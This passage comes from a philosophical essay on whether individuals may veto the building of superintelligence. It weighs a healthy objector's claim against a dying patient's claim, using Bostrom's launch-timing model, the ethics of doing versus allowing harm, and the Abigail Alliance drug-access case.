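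Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. As with the nuclear test, a small group, in this case a few thousand physicists, was imposing the risk, if there was one, on everyone. The physicists replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. That is much better evidence than a calculation, because similar collisions had in effect already happened many times. Excluding vanishingly small probabilities would therefore have allowed the collider to go ahead, and rightly. But some objectors were unpersuaded and went to court. If each of them could decide for herself what counted as vanishingly small, the collider would never have started, so the exclusion works only if someone other than the objector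 applies it.

The leaders of the nine countries with nuclear weapons put people everywhere at risk, including billions who live in countries without them. A full-scale nuclear war might not kill everyone, but nobody could compensate the dead. If the argument works for AI, a farmer in Paraguay can probably forbid nuclear arsenals too. Many people would welcome abolition as a goal, but ordering it immediately is more dangerous, because if only some governments obeyed, the others might be more tempted to use their weapons. Defenders of nuclear deterrence would add that the weapons have prevented wars between great powers. It is easier to justify forbidding someone to start imposing a risk than forbidding him to continue, since he may have no safe way to stop. The veto is therefore better suited to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, than to nuclear weapons.

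Some virologists alter viruses in the laboratory to make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. An altered virus could escape and start one itself. Many scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A few laboratories impose the risk of an escape on everyone. Few experts expect an escaped virus to kill all of humanity, but the people it killed could no more be compensated than people killed by a rogue AI.

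The veto would probably let someone forbid the most dangerous of these experiments unless the virologists could show that they needed them and had no safer way to get the same knowledge. That seems right, but it would be less welcome if an objector could also forbid ordinary work on influenza vaccines, which involves live viruses too and saves many lives every year. Both kinds of work aim to prevent deaths, so the judgement has to rest on how dangerous each experiment is and how much it adds.

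Carbon emissions are different because the risk does not come from a few people. Nearly everyone causes some emissions, and no single car or power station adds more than a little to the danger. The limited veto therefore would not let one person forbid the burning of coal, oil and gas, which is fortunate because people need heated houses and ambulances. But people do not impose the risk on one another equally. A typical American causes many times the emissions of a typical villager in Chad, who may lose her crops or her life to a drought she did almost nothing to cause. Her complaint looks as strong as anybody's, but the limited veto gives her no way to stop the emissions that endanger her.

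Jonas would have seen this as a serious omission. Dinneen reports that Jonas worried less about sudden nuclear war, which he thought fear would mostly prevent, than about a slow catastrophe from growing production, consumption and population. In such cases, Jonas wrote, what matters is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed". A veto aimed at a few identifiable people cannot prevent a danger that everybody creates a little at a time. Taxes and treaties would have to deal with it.

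The veto would, however, apply to some remedies for climate change. A single government might be able to spray enough sulphate particles to cool the whole planet, which would impose on everyone a risk that nobody could avoid and few could impose in return. Anyone who feared the effect on rainfall could forbid the spraying, unless the government could justify it. Someone else might therefore be able to block an attempt to save the fields of the villager in Chad, even though she could not forbid the emissions that are drying them out.

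## The reply that blocking AI also endangers people

Someone who stops a government from cooling the planet may leave other people's crops to fail, and someone who stops the development of advanced AI may leave other people to die of diseases it could have cured. A healthy woman of thirty might want to forbid superintelligence because it could kill her. A man of sixty with motor neurone disease, who expects to live about two more years, might want to forbid anyone from blocking it because it could save him. If the danger to her life gives her a veto over building it, the danger to his life seems to give him a veto over blocking it.

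The dying patient's complaint against a ban on superintelligence matches the objector's complaint against AI at almost every point in the argument for a limited veto. A few legislators and officials would pass and enforce the ban, and he would do nothing comparable to them. He would not live to benefit from the extra years of safety research. Nobody could compensate him for his death, and his doctors can identify him. If blocking AI counts as imposing a risk on him, the argument for her veto also gives him a veto over the ban.

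Each can then veto what the other wants. Companies may not build superintelligence without her permission, and governments may not stop the companies without his. Whether or not companies build it, someone is wronged. Among eight billion people, there will always be some healthy people who fear superintelligence and some dying people who hope for it.

One way out is to let people veto only changes, but this would preserve the status quo however bad it was. If a dangerous machine had kept thousands of patients alive for a century, any one of them could forbid the neighbours to switch it off, even though the neighbours could have forbidden anyone to build it. The two sides would also disagree about what the status quo is, since the woman can point out that nobody has built superintelligence yet, and the man that several companies are already trying to.

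His chance of benefiting may well be slim. Superintelligence would have to arrive, find a treatment and get it to him within two years, and new medicines usually spend longer than that in trials. But what she fears may not happen either, and a man with so little time left has good reason to care about even a 5% chance.

### Precautions that rule each other out

Governments face a similar problem when they try to avoid every risk. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein criticised the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments should regulate anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, even on weak evidence and at high cost, because regulation creates dangers too. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until they are sure it is safe, they protect some patients from its side effects but deprive others of a treatment they need. The principle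 therefore forbids both selling the drug and banning it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice only some risks.

A government can solve this problem by choosing a better rule, such as comparing the dangers on both sides. Vetoes make this harder. If the woman and the man both hold absolute vetoes, the government can neither allow AI development nor block it. If their vetoes can be overridden, somebody has to weigh his chance of a cure against her chance of being killed, which is the kind of calculation that people who want vetoes usually hope to avoid.

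Sunstein recommends extra precautions against worst cases, which could include extinction caused by AI. One man's death from motor neurone disease would not qualify, but superintelligence might prevent an enormous number of deaths in total.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could eventually prevent most of these deaths, so refusing to build it is not a safe choice. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease rather than to someone offered a game of Russian roulette, who can decline and go home unharmed. Without a bypass operation, the patient might live for a few months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. She might die on the operating table, but if she survives, she may have many healthy years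 ahead.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. His earlier work often put future generations first, but here he says that their interests need a separate analysis. This focus on living people makes his paper especially relevant to vetoes, because only they could hold one.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine will give everyone the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone whose risk of dying stayed that low would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching it increases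 life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

A person who expects to live *A* more years without superintelligence and *B* more years if its development succeeds has a higher life expectancy if it is developed, provided that *x*, the probability that it kills them immediately, is less than 1 − *A*/*B*.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for better quality of life. If success added 20 years and made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 67%. He does not conclude that a 97% risk would be acceptable. When a reader took him to mean this, he replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the given assumptions.

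One of those assumptions is that a year a thousand years from now matters as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, which economists represent by discounting later years. If each year counts about 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 are worth about 18. The threshold then falls from 97% to about 44%.

People also tend to dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. He borrows a formula from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length raised to the power 0.74, so each extra year adds a little less than the last. Someone with these preferences would take the coin toss only if heads multiplied her remaining years by at least 2.55. Combining this caution with the 3% discount lowers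 the threshold to about 35%.

A much more cautious person could still be reasonable. As with payments for bearing a risk, someone who thinks that even the best possible future would improve her life only a little should refuse all but small gambles. Bostrom considers a related view he calls the "full cup", that living much beyond seventy adds little to a good life. He suspects that people find this attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to live through the coming year, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would want to live another thousand.

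### What waiting would be worth

Most people who want a pause in AI development hope that researchers will use the time to make AI safer, and do not want to give up its benefits forever. Bostrom therefore also considers how long to wait if the risk of catastrophe falls by some percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes.

Suppose that superintelligence built now would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of research reduces this risk by a tenth. Waiting a year would then cut the risk by two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model one person in 40 would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life without the delay. Waiting would therefore lower the average person's chance of a very long life by 80% of 1/40, or two percentage points. At a risk of about 20%, the gain and the loss cancel out.

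Launching immediately is best in this model if

*x* < (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, *m*₁ is the rate of 1/1,400 after a success, and *r* measures how quickly research reduces the risk. If research removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The threshold then depends on how productive the research is:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Highest risk at which launching immediately is best |
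|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 1% |

The 97% therefore applies only if waiting would achieve nothing. If research halves the risk every year, people should wait even when the risk is only 5%, although not for long. When the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is just under four years if research halves the risk each year, and more than nine years if it removes only a tenth of it a year. The best delay is longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

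The launch date for superintelligence that is best for people now alive may still be dangerous. Bostrom also ran the model with discounting, risk aversion and a quality of life that doubles after success. On those assumptions, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight years, and superintelligence would then still have about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

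The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would be 200 million of the world's eight billion people, but the actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, using the real death rate means that launching immediately is best only when the risk is below about 6%, rather than 19%.

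Bostrom expects research to go fastest once developers have a system that is nearly ready, because they can then test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to reach that point, and research reduces the risk by 5% a year in the meantime. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk was 50% at the start, the best pause after those five years is about 16 months. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since speeding up the first five years, if people could do so, would also improve the outcome in his model.

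These rates are unmeasured assumptions. If safety research depends more on years of slow theoretical work than on access to the finished system, hurrying through the first stage would shorten the period most useful to it. The result still gives some support to a suspensive veto, which could delay the final step until tests showed that a system was safe enough. It supports a permanent ban only if the risk is very high and research is achieving almost nothing.

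Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the date, and a badly designed pause could make things worse, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries.

### Why the old, the sick and the poor should want AI sooner

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the average of 40 years. Suppose again that a success would add 20 years to everyone's life. The healthy woman, who expects to live another 50 years, gains expected years of life only if the risk is below 1 − 50/70, or 29%. The man with two years left gains if it is below 1 − 2/22, or 91%.

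If the risk is 40%, launching would reduce her expected remaining life from 50 years to 42 and increase his from two years to about 13. They may agree about every fact and both reason correctly, yet she should want to block the launch, while he would want it to go ahead. Better information would not settle this disagreement, so vetoes can deadlock even when neither side is confused.

If a success would bring 1,400 years, almost any gamble would be worth taking for both of them. Her threshold would be about 96% and his 99.9%. But they could still disagree about when to take it. Suppose a five-year pause would reduce the risk from 20% to 5%. Launching now would give each of them 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. On Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate, she has about a 90% chance of surviving the pause, so pausing would raise her expected remaining life to about 1,208 years. He has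 only an 8% chance of surviving it, so pausing would cut his to about 111. The pause would therefore be prudent for her, but he would lose about 90% of his expected years.

Poverty has a similar effect because poor people have less to lose. If a second woman also has 50 years left, but success would make each year of her life twice as good, her threshold rises from 29% to 64%. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as some theories of justice recommend, the best launch date for society as a whole also moves earlier.

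Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years. He also thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, since the dying man may want to wait for his granddaughter's sake while she may want to hurry for his.

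Bostrom's conclusion about the poor depends on their sharing in the benefits. A villager with 40 years left might have only a one in four chance of ever receiving a treatment that would give her 20 more. A success would raise her expected remaining life from 40 years to 45, so she should refuse any risk of death above about 11%. Bostrom acknowledges that the countries leading AI development might gain more than others, but he leaves this out of his calculations. Anyone who argues for a quick launch on behalf of the poor therefore has to show that the benefits would reach them.

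### Whether AI would protect humanity from other dangers

The comparison with surgery works better for one person than for humanity. The man with motor neurone disease will soon die if nothing changes, but humanity can outlive all its present members, as it always has. To justify risking humanity's survival for humanity's own sake, one has to argue that humanity is in danger too.

Bostrom argues that blocking AI would also endanger people, because superintelligence could help them avoid wars and defend themselves against engineered diseases, and he expects the danger from other technologies to grow. Scott Aaronson gave a similar reason for accepting a 2% risk of extinction. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival could justify that risk if other threats had a 2% chance of destroying humanity and AI would remove them all. If AI removed only half of that danger, the highest risk worth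 taking would be about 1%.

AI might also increase the other dangers for a time. Bostrom worries that systems just short of superintelligence could help more people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. He therefore wants any pause at that stage to be short, but the same worry could be a reason not to reach that stage quickly.

The best delay is also much longer if the aim is to keep humanity alive. Bostrom describes a simple 2021 model by D. Binder in which people choose when to launch superintelligence while other threats to humanity continue. Suppose those threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, AI would end them, and research reduces an initial 20% risk from AI by a tenth each year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest after a wait of about 29 years, when the risk from AI has fallen below 1%. With the same initial risk and rate of research, Bostrom's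 model for people now alive gives a delay of about eight months. His delay is shorter because the model counts deaths from old age, which do not threaten the survival of the species.

Aaronson's 2% and Bostrom's 97% therefore measure different things. The 2% is how much risk to humanity Aaronson would accept for the sake of AI, and the 97% is the risk below which a gamble would lengthen the average life. A person with a veto could consider either figure and still refuse, because neither establishes how much she must care about living longer or about what happens after her death.

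### Whose preferences count, and who decides

Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom counts years of good life and mostly ignores what people want. He imagines asking an ordinary person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to a thousand. He expects her to think the question is mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more willing than a student to take the chance, but he finds rushing ahead abhorrent. He also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

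Häggström cites no survey, and people often change their minds when a possibility becomes real. Few of the people who find talk of living to a thousand absurd would turn down a cure for their own cancer. He grants that someone might say people are confused about what they really want, but he considers acting on that view paternalistic, and he rejects it when everybody might die as a result. That seems right, since patients are entitled to refuse an operation even for foolish reasons.

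He is also struck that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He himself asks for collective consent, as he did in his earlier paper, and now specifies that this means a solid majority of the world's population.

A reader on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, made a similar complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom had posted there. The reader thought the paper replaced the patient with a planner who decides when to operate on her. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can help her make it. He said one can study the consequences of different choices without settling who ought to choose.

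His answer is fair as a defence of the research, but it weakens the analogy. One patient can weigh the odds and accept them for herself. Developing superintelligence would be like operating on all eight billion people at once, including those who had refused. Bostrom's numbers may be an excellent reason for the dying man to consent, but they do not entitle him or a company to consent for the woman.

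The same reader pointed out that people want things the calculation ignores, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay and concern for parents favours speed, and that a wish for the world to continue belongs in the separate analysis he had put aside. Another critic compared focusing only on people now alive to the outlook of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care whom he kills to avoid it. The critic added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom said he wasn't claiming that focusing only on living people was correct, but he thought it might be one part of a sensible view and so worth working out by itself.

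Some readers doubted that everyone would get the long lives, and others feared that powerful people might use superintelligence to keep the rest in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model cannot represent that outcome because death is the worst thing that can happen in it. Others objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. He does calculate that lower death rates would make longer pauses worthwhile, and he accepts that specialised AI might help lower them. The dying man could then ask for medical AI that poses no threat to the woman, though it might not come in time for him.

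Suppose that, instead of taking a 97% chance of killing everyone, someone killed 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this plan is worth the same as the gamble, because a person who did not know which group she would be in would have the same life expectancy either way. But almost everyone would call the plan mass murder. In response to this objection, Bostrom said that the plan would also produce extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same.

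That distinction can also help his opponents. If killing people is worse than letting them die, building a machine that may kill the healthy woman needs a stronger justification than not building one that may save the dying man, so his veto would be weaker than hers.

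## Whether blocking AI counts as imposing a risk

In the 1980s the British philosopher Philippa Foot used two rescue cases to illustrate the difference between killing people and letting them die. In the first, a man is racing in a jeep to save five people from a rising tide when he hears that one other person is in danger somewhere else. He drives on, because stopping would leave the five to drown. In the second, the one person is trapped on the narrow road, and the driver can reach the five only by running over him. Most people think the driver may leave the one to die in the first case but may not run him over in the second, although five people live and one dies in both.

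An AI company that hopes to cure diseases is like the driver, the patients are like the people on the beach, and the healthy woman is like the person on the road. The company might not harm her, which weakens her complaint. Its work also endangers everyone else, including the patients, but a patient who accepts the danger for himself cannot accept it for her.

### Killing and letting die

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot thought that people do harm when they start or sustain the chain of events that leads to it, and merely allow harm when they fail to stop that chain or when they remove something that would have stopped it. Motor neurone disease was killing the man before anyone proposed a ban on superintelligence, whereas an AI takeover would begin with something the company did. Foot also thought that people's rights against interference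 are generally stronger than their rights to help.

A company that develops a dangerous AI may be imposing a risk, even though it might object that the AI would do the killing. Similarly, a breeder whose dogs sometimes attack strangers starts the chain of events when he lets one loose in a park, even if he hopes it will behave. Fiona Woollard, a philosopher who defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm, thinks that how it applies to the designers of machines depends partly on norms that society has yet to settle.

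James Rachels denied that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in itself. In his best-known example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems just as wicked as Smith. If Rachels is right, a government that lets patients die cannot excuse itself by saying that it killed nobody.

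Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. The police need less reason to enter a house than a stranger does, but a police break-in without good reason is at least as bad as a burglary. Quinn explained why killing should need more justification. If others were allowed to kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community, and he would have no real say over it. This argument supports the woman's objection better than a comparison of probabilities does. The man's say over his own body lets him refuse treatment, but it does not obviously let him require others to run risks so that he can have it.

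Supporters of AI may instead compare building superintelligence to turning a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one, which many people think is permissible for a bystander. The cases might look similar because everyone is already going to die. But the bystander redirects an existing danger, while an AI company would create a new one. Most people would not let a surgeon kill a healthy visitor and use her organs to save five patients, even though the patients were already dying.

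A strict rule against doing harm could revive the problem of paralysis, because almost everything people do has distant effects that hurt somebody. Charlotte Unruh answers that doing harm is especially hard to justify only when the act raises someone's risk beforehand. Building superintelligence would clearly raise the healthy woman's chance of dying soon. On Bostrom's life-expectancy model, it might still lengthen her life on average, so a company could claim to be lowering her risk overall. But a surgeon who expects an operation to lengthen a patient's life still needs her permission.

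### The baseline

To tell harming from failing to help, we need a baseline, a situation with which to compare what someone does. Suppose a neighbour stops driving an old man to his hospital appointments. The neighbour makes him worse off than if the lifts had continued, but if the baseline is a world in which he never had a neighbour, he has merely stopped receiving help.

People's judgements can shift when only the description changes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one plan would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain plan. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under the certain plan, only 22% chose it. Someone who says that a ban on AI "kills" patients may likewise be changing only the description.

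The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks the right baseline is usually what would happen if the agent did not intervene. If the company does nothing, the woman stays alive and the man dies of his disease. The company would therefore endanger her by building superintelligence, but would only fail to help him by stopping. If the government does nothing, however, the company keeps working and the man may get his cure. Compared with that, a ban makes him worse off. The test therefore counts against both the company's building superintelligence and the government's banning it.

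Kamm also points out that when one person merely lets another die, the one who dies loses only life he would have had with that person's help. Under a ban, the dying man would lose life that the company's help might have given him, and the government would be stopping the company from helping. A ban is therefore more than a simple case of letting die.

A supporter of the ban could choose a different baseline, in which nobody wrongs anybody. If a thief has been paying a sick friend's medical bills, the police make the friend worse off by arresting the thief, but they do not wrong the friend, who had no claim to stolen money. If the company has no right to endanger the woman, the man likewise has no claim to cures that depend on endangering her. The thief example is persuasive because everyone agrees that theft is wrong. But people disagree about whether building superintelligence is wrong,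 so a baseline that assumes it is wrong cannot settle the question.

### Stopping a willing rescuer

The woman would do more than decline to pay for medical research. She would stop other people from paying for it with their own money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases of this kind from McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). In one, a man jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net beneath him, and the man's enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to have killed him. In the other, a man learns that his accountant is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village, and he phones to stop the payment. He seems only to have let the villagers die.

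On McMahan's account, someone who withdraws aid merely allows harm if the aid was his own and it either needs more from him or has not yet begun to work. The man owned the money, and it had not reached the village, whereas the enemy did not own the net. A ban on AI is like the first case in that the cures do not exist yet, but like the second in that the companies hoping to find them are using resources that belong to neither the woman nor the government. The ban therefore fails McMahan's ownership requirement, if one can extend it from withdrawing aid to preventing it.

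Other philosophers classify these cases differently. Foot's account seems to treat them all as allowing harm. Matthew Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as a separate category. He thinks it is usually no worse than letting them die, but worse when the person who prevents it doesn't own what they need to be saved. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think removing a barrier to harm falls between doing harm and merely allowing it. On most of these views, banning AI needs more justification than refusing to fund it.

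The woman's best reply is that the firefighter's net endangers nobody. If he could bring it only by driving through a crowd, someone who blocked the road to avoid being run over would also be stopping a rescue, but nobody would compare her to the enemy who took the net. Likewise, the man trapped on Foot's road would be entitled to puncture the jeep's tyres if he could, although the five would drown.

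This reply depends on how dangerous the rescue is. If the jeep would pass a hundred metres away, with a one-in-a-million chance of swerving into him, he could not justify puncturing its tyres. The woman's right to interfere therefore weakens as the risk to her shrinks. If she is simply mistaken about the danger, she has stopped a rescue for nothing, though without the enemy's malice.

### Patients who claimed a right to unapproved drugs

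American courts have considered a claim much like the dying man's. *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (Griffith, 2007) concerned terminally ill patients and their supporters who wanted access to drugs that had passed only Phase I. This first stage of human testing typically involves 20 to 80 people and mainly checks whether a drug is safe enough to test further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally forbids companies to sell a drug until it has passed the later stages as well. The patients said that testing took nearly seven years on average, more time than they had.

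A three-judge panel sided with the patients in an opinion by Rogers (2006) that covered mentally competent adults with no approved treatment left. The full court overturned that decision by eight votes to two (FDA Law Blog, *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case*, 2007). In January 2008, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to the petition tracker Certpool.

The patients relied partly on the law against interfering with rescue, which makes a person liable for wrongly preventing someone from giving another person necessary aid. A federal court had applied a similar principle to a deputy sheriff who stopped people from rescuing a drowning boy. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court that decided the case, answered that nobody knew whether the drugs were necessary, since only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. Judge Rogers, now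 in the minority, replied that a driver speeding towards a cliff needs to brake even though he cannot know whether the car will stop in time. She seems right, because a small chance matters a great deal to someone who has no other, including the man who hopes that superintelligence will cure him.

The patients also argued that since American law lets people refuse treatment even when they will die without it, they should be equally free to fight for their lives. The judges in the majority thought that a right to refuse a treatment does not imply a right to obtain one. The woman who refuses the risk from AI is claiming something closer to the right to refuse treatment, which the law protects. The man could answer that he is only asking the government to let a willing company try to treat him, not to treat him itself.

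The majority asked whether the right was deeply rooted in American history, so their answer is weak evidence about whether the patients had a moral right. Congress later partly sided with the patients. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets many such patients take drugs that have completed Phase I trials without the FDA's permission, if the manufacturer agrees.

The drugs in this case endangered only the patients who chose to take them. If a new treatment used a live, contagious virus that might escape from the ward and kill everyone in the city, a patient's willingness to risk his own life would not settle whether his doctors could use it, because his neighbours' lives would be at risk too. Even Judge Rogers would have let the FDA defend its policy by proving a compelling interest, and protecting the neighbours' lives is an obvious candidate. She cited an English case of 1609 in which passengers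 could lawfully throw another man's goods overboard to save lives, but sacrificing the man himself would go much further.

So someone who thinks the patients deserved to win can still deny that the dying man may insist on superintelligence. But if the virus had only a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping, the neighbours would have little to complain about. The ruling doesn't support giving the woman a veto either, because the majority thought Congress and the agencies should weigh the uncertain risks and benefits of medical technology, and by that reasoning they would also weigh hers.

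### Whether a delay can be undone

A society that is unsure whether banning superintelligence would be a mistake has a good reason to prefer a ban, because a government could lift it later, whereas if a company killed everyone by mistake, no one could correct it.

The dying man will object that nobody can undo the harm a pause does to him. At the present death rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause, and ending the pause would not bring any of them back. A 4% chance of killing all eight billion people would cause about as many deaths on average. Superintelligence would prevent only some of the 310 million deaths, since it would need time to find treatments and get them to people, but the deaths it could have prevented would still be permanent.

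Humanity can end a delay later, but that does not help the people who die during it. A veto would belong to individuals, and the sick man's death would be as final for him as the objector's would be for her. The option of lifting a delay therefore gives a government a reason for caution, but it does not make her personal claim stronger than his. She could add that without AI he would die of his disease and she would not, but that argument concerns who causes the death.

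A ban might also be harder to lift than it looks. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The people who set the date for superintelligence would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they might prefer to wait a few decades. By the time they were old, younger people with the same preference would be in charge. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it if a single dominant power or an international body controls the timing.

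Governments do repeal bans, however. The United States ended Prohibition after 13 years, when enough voters had seen its effects. People living under a ban on superintelligence could not see what they were missing in the same way, but they could keep arguing about the ban, which they could not do after extinction.

### Safer ways to find the cures

If the jeep driver could take a longer road and still reach the five in time, he would have no excuse for running anyone over. Similarly, the dying man does not need superintelligence if something less dangerous can find him a cure. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already helps biologists study diseases, and hardly anyone fears that it will escape human control.

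Ordinary medical progress could also make delaying superintelligence less harmful, because people would live longer. Suppose people became confident that within five years doctors would slow the decline caused by ageing by 90%. Bostrom thinks it might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Over those 50 years, they would face about the same risk of death as they now face in less than ten. People could change their plans before the treatment arrived, because a reliable forecast of it would already make delay less harmful.

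But he doubts such treatments will come quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. The same delays might hold up cures discovered by superintelligence, unless it could also shorten the trials.

Narrower AI has its own dangers. A program that is good at designing medicines might also be good at designing biological weapons, and so need strict controls too. It may be hard to say which systems count as narrow. If curing motor neurone disease required an AI that could plan experiments, run a laboratory and revise its own methods, that AI might be close to the kind of system the woman fears.

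An alternative also has to come in time. If taking the longer road meant reaching the beach after high tide, it would be no use to the five. A medical program that took 15 years to find a cure might satisfy a 30-year-old with a slow disease, but it would not help a man with two years left. Alternatives therefore weaken some patients' complaints against a ban much more than others'.

The woman has to consider alternatives too. She needs safety, so she would have no good reason to forbid superintelligence if developers could build it with a negligible risk of catastrophe. At present, nobody can show her how to do that.

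### Harms that a ban would cause

Blocking AI can harm people as well as deny them benefits. A patient who dies because nobody built an AI that might have cured him loses a benefit, but a technician killed when a foreign air force bombs his data centre is harmed by whoever ordered the bombing. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and several of them would be harms in this sense.

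One risk of blocking AI comes from enforcement. To prevent secret work on AI, governments might need to track advanced chips and inspect data centres all over the world. If ordinary computers became powerful enough to build dangerous systems, the surveillance might have to extend to offices and homes. Bostrom fears that strong controls could lead towards totalitarian government.

A ban might also push AI development out of sight. If it exempted national security, development would move from companies to armed forces. Bostrom expects this could mean more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and possibly worse safety research. It could also make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. Less scrupulous developers might carry on secretly elsewhere.

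Countries that signed an agreement might also accuse one another of cheating. Each would have a reason to cheat if it thought the others were, and an accusation could lead to conflict. A war between nuclear powers would endanger people who had never heard of the agreement.

A pause could be more dangerous when it ends than when it begins. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while the pause prevented anyone from using them to train larger models. When it ended, developers could suddenly build much more capable systems, and people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker ones in between.

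A supporter of the ban could blame other people for most of this. The cheats would build the secret systems, and whoever restarted development would cause the sudden jump, which the woman could then try to forbid. This is partly true, but AI companies make a similar excuse when they say that their rivals would build superintelligence anyway. If a company is responsible for the foreseeable results of joining a race, so is a government that tries to stop one.

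Enforcing a ban on AI imposes a risk on the people it endangers in almost the same way that building superintelligence does. If a few governments threatened to bomb any country that broke the ban, they would be imposing a risk of nuclear war on billions of people who could impose nothing similar in return and whom nobody could compensate. A healthy farmer in Kenya who expected nothing from AI could object to this for the same reasons that the woman objects to superintelligence. Unlike the dying man, he would not be asking anyone to rescue him.

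But he objects to the means. The police may not fire into a crowd to stop a bank robber, but that does not permit the robbery. The farmer can forbid the bombing and still support the ban, as long as governments can enforce it with inspections and fines. If they could enforce it only by threatening war, the woman would have to choose between a ban that violated other people's rights and one that did not work.

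The size of these risks also depends on what kind of pause people choose. Bostrom thinks a leading developer that used its head start to take extra precautions would cause few of these problems, since such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months, so the pause would be short. A moratorium by one government would carry more of the risks. An international prohibition with proper inspections might prevent secret military work, but Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent and to need global policing.

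He calls the ways a pause could go wrong "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities for them. Some of these harms could also happen without a ban, since a race to build superintelligence gives governments reasons to militarise AI and threaten one another, so only the additional danger counts against the ban. Someone who thinks the additional danger is small and the chance of extinction is 10% will still find the woman's complaint much stronger than the farmer's. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and enforcement would probably start a war should conclude the opposite.

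### A veto for one side, or a heavier weight

The dying man does not have a veto like the woman's. He has a strong interest in being rescued, but the person trapped on Foot's road does not have to let the jeep run them over, however many people it could rescue on the beach. The dying man can therefore object to violent or oppressive enforcement of a ban and demand that others count his death as a serious loss, but he cannot forbid people to protect the woman merely because he would benefit from the gamble.

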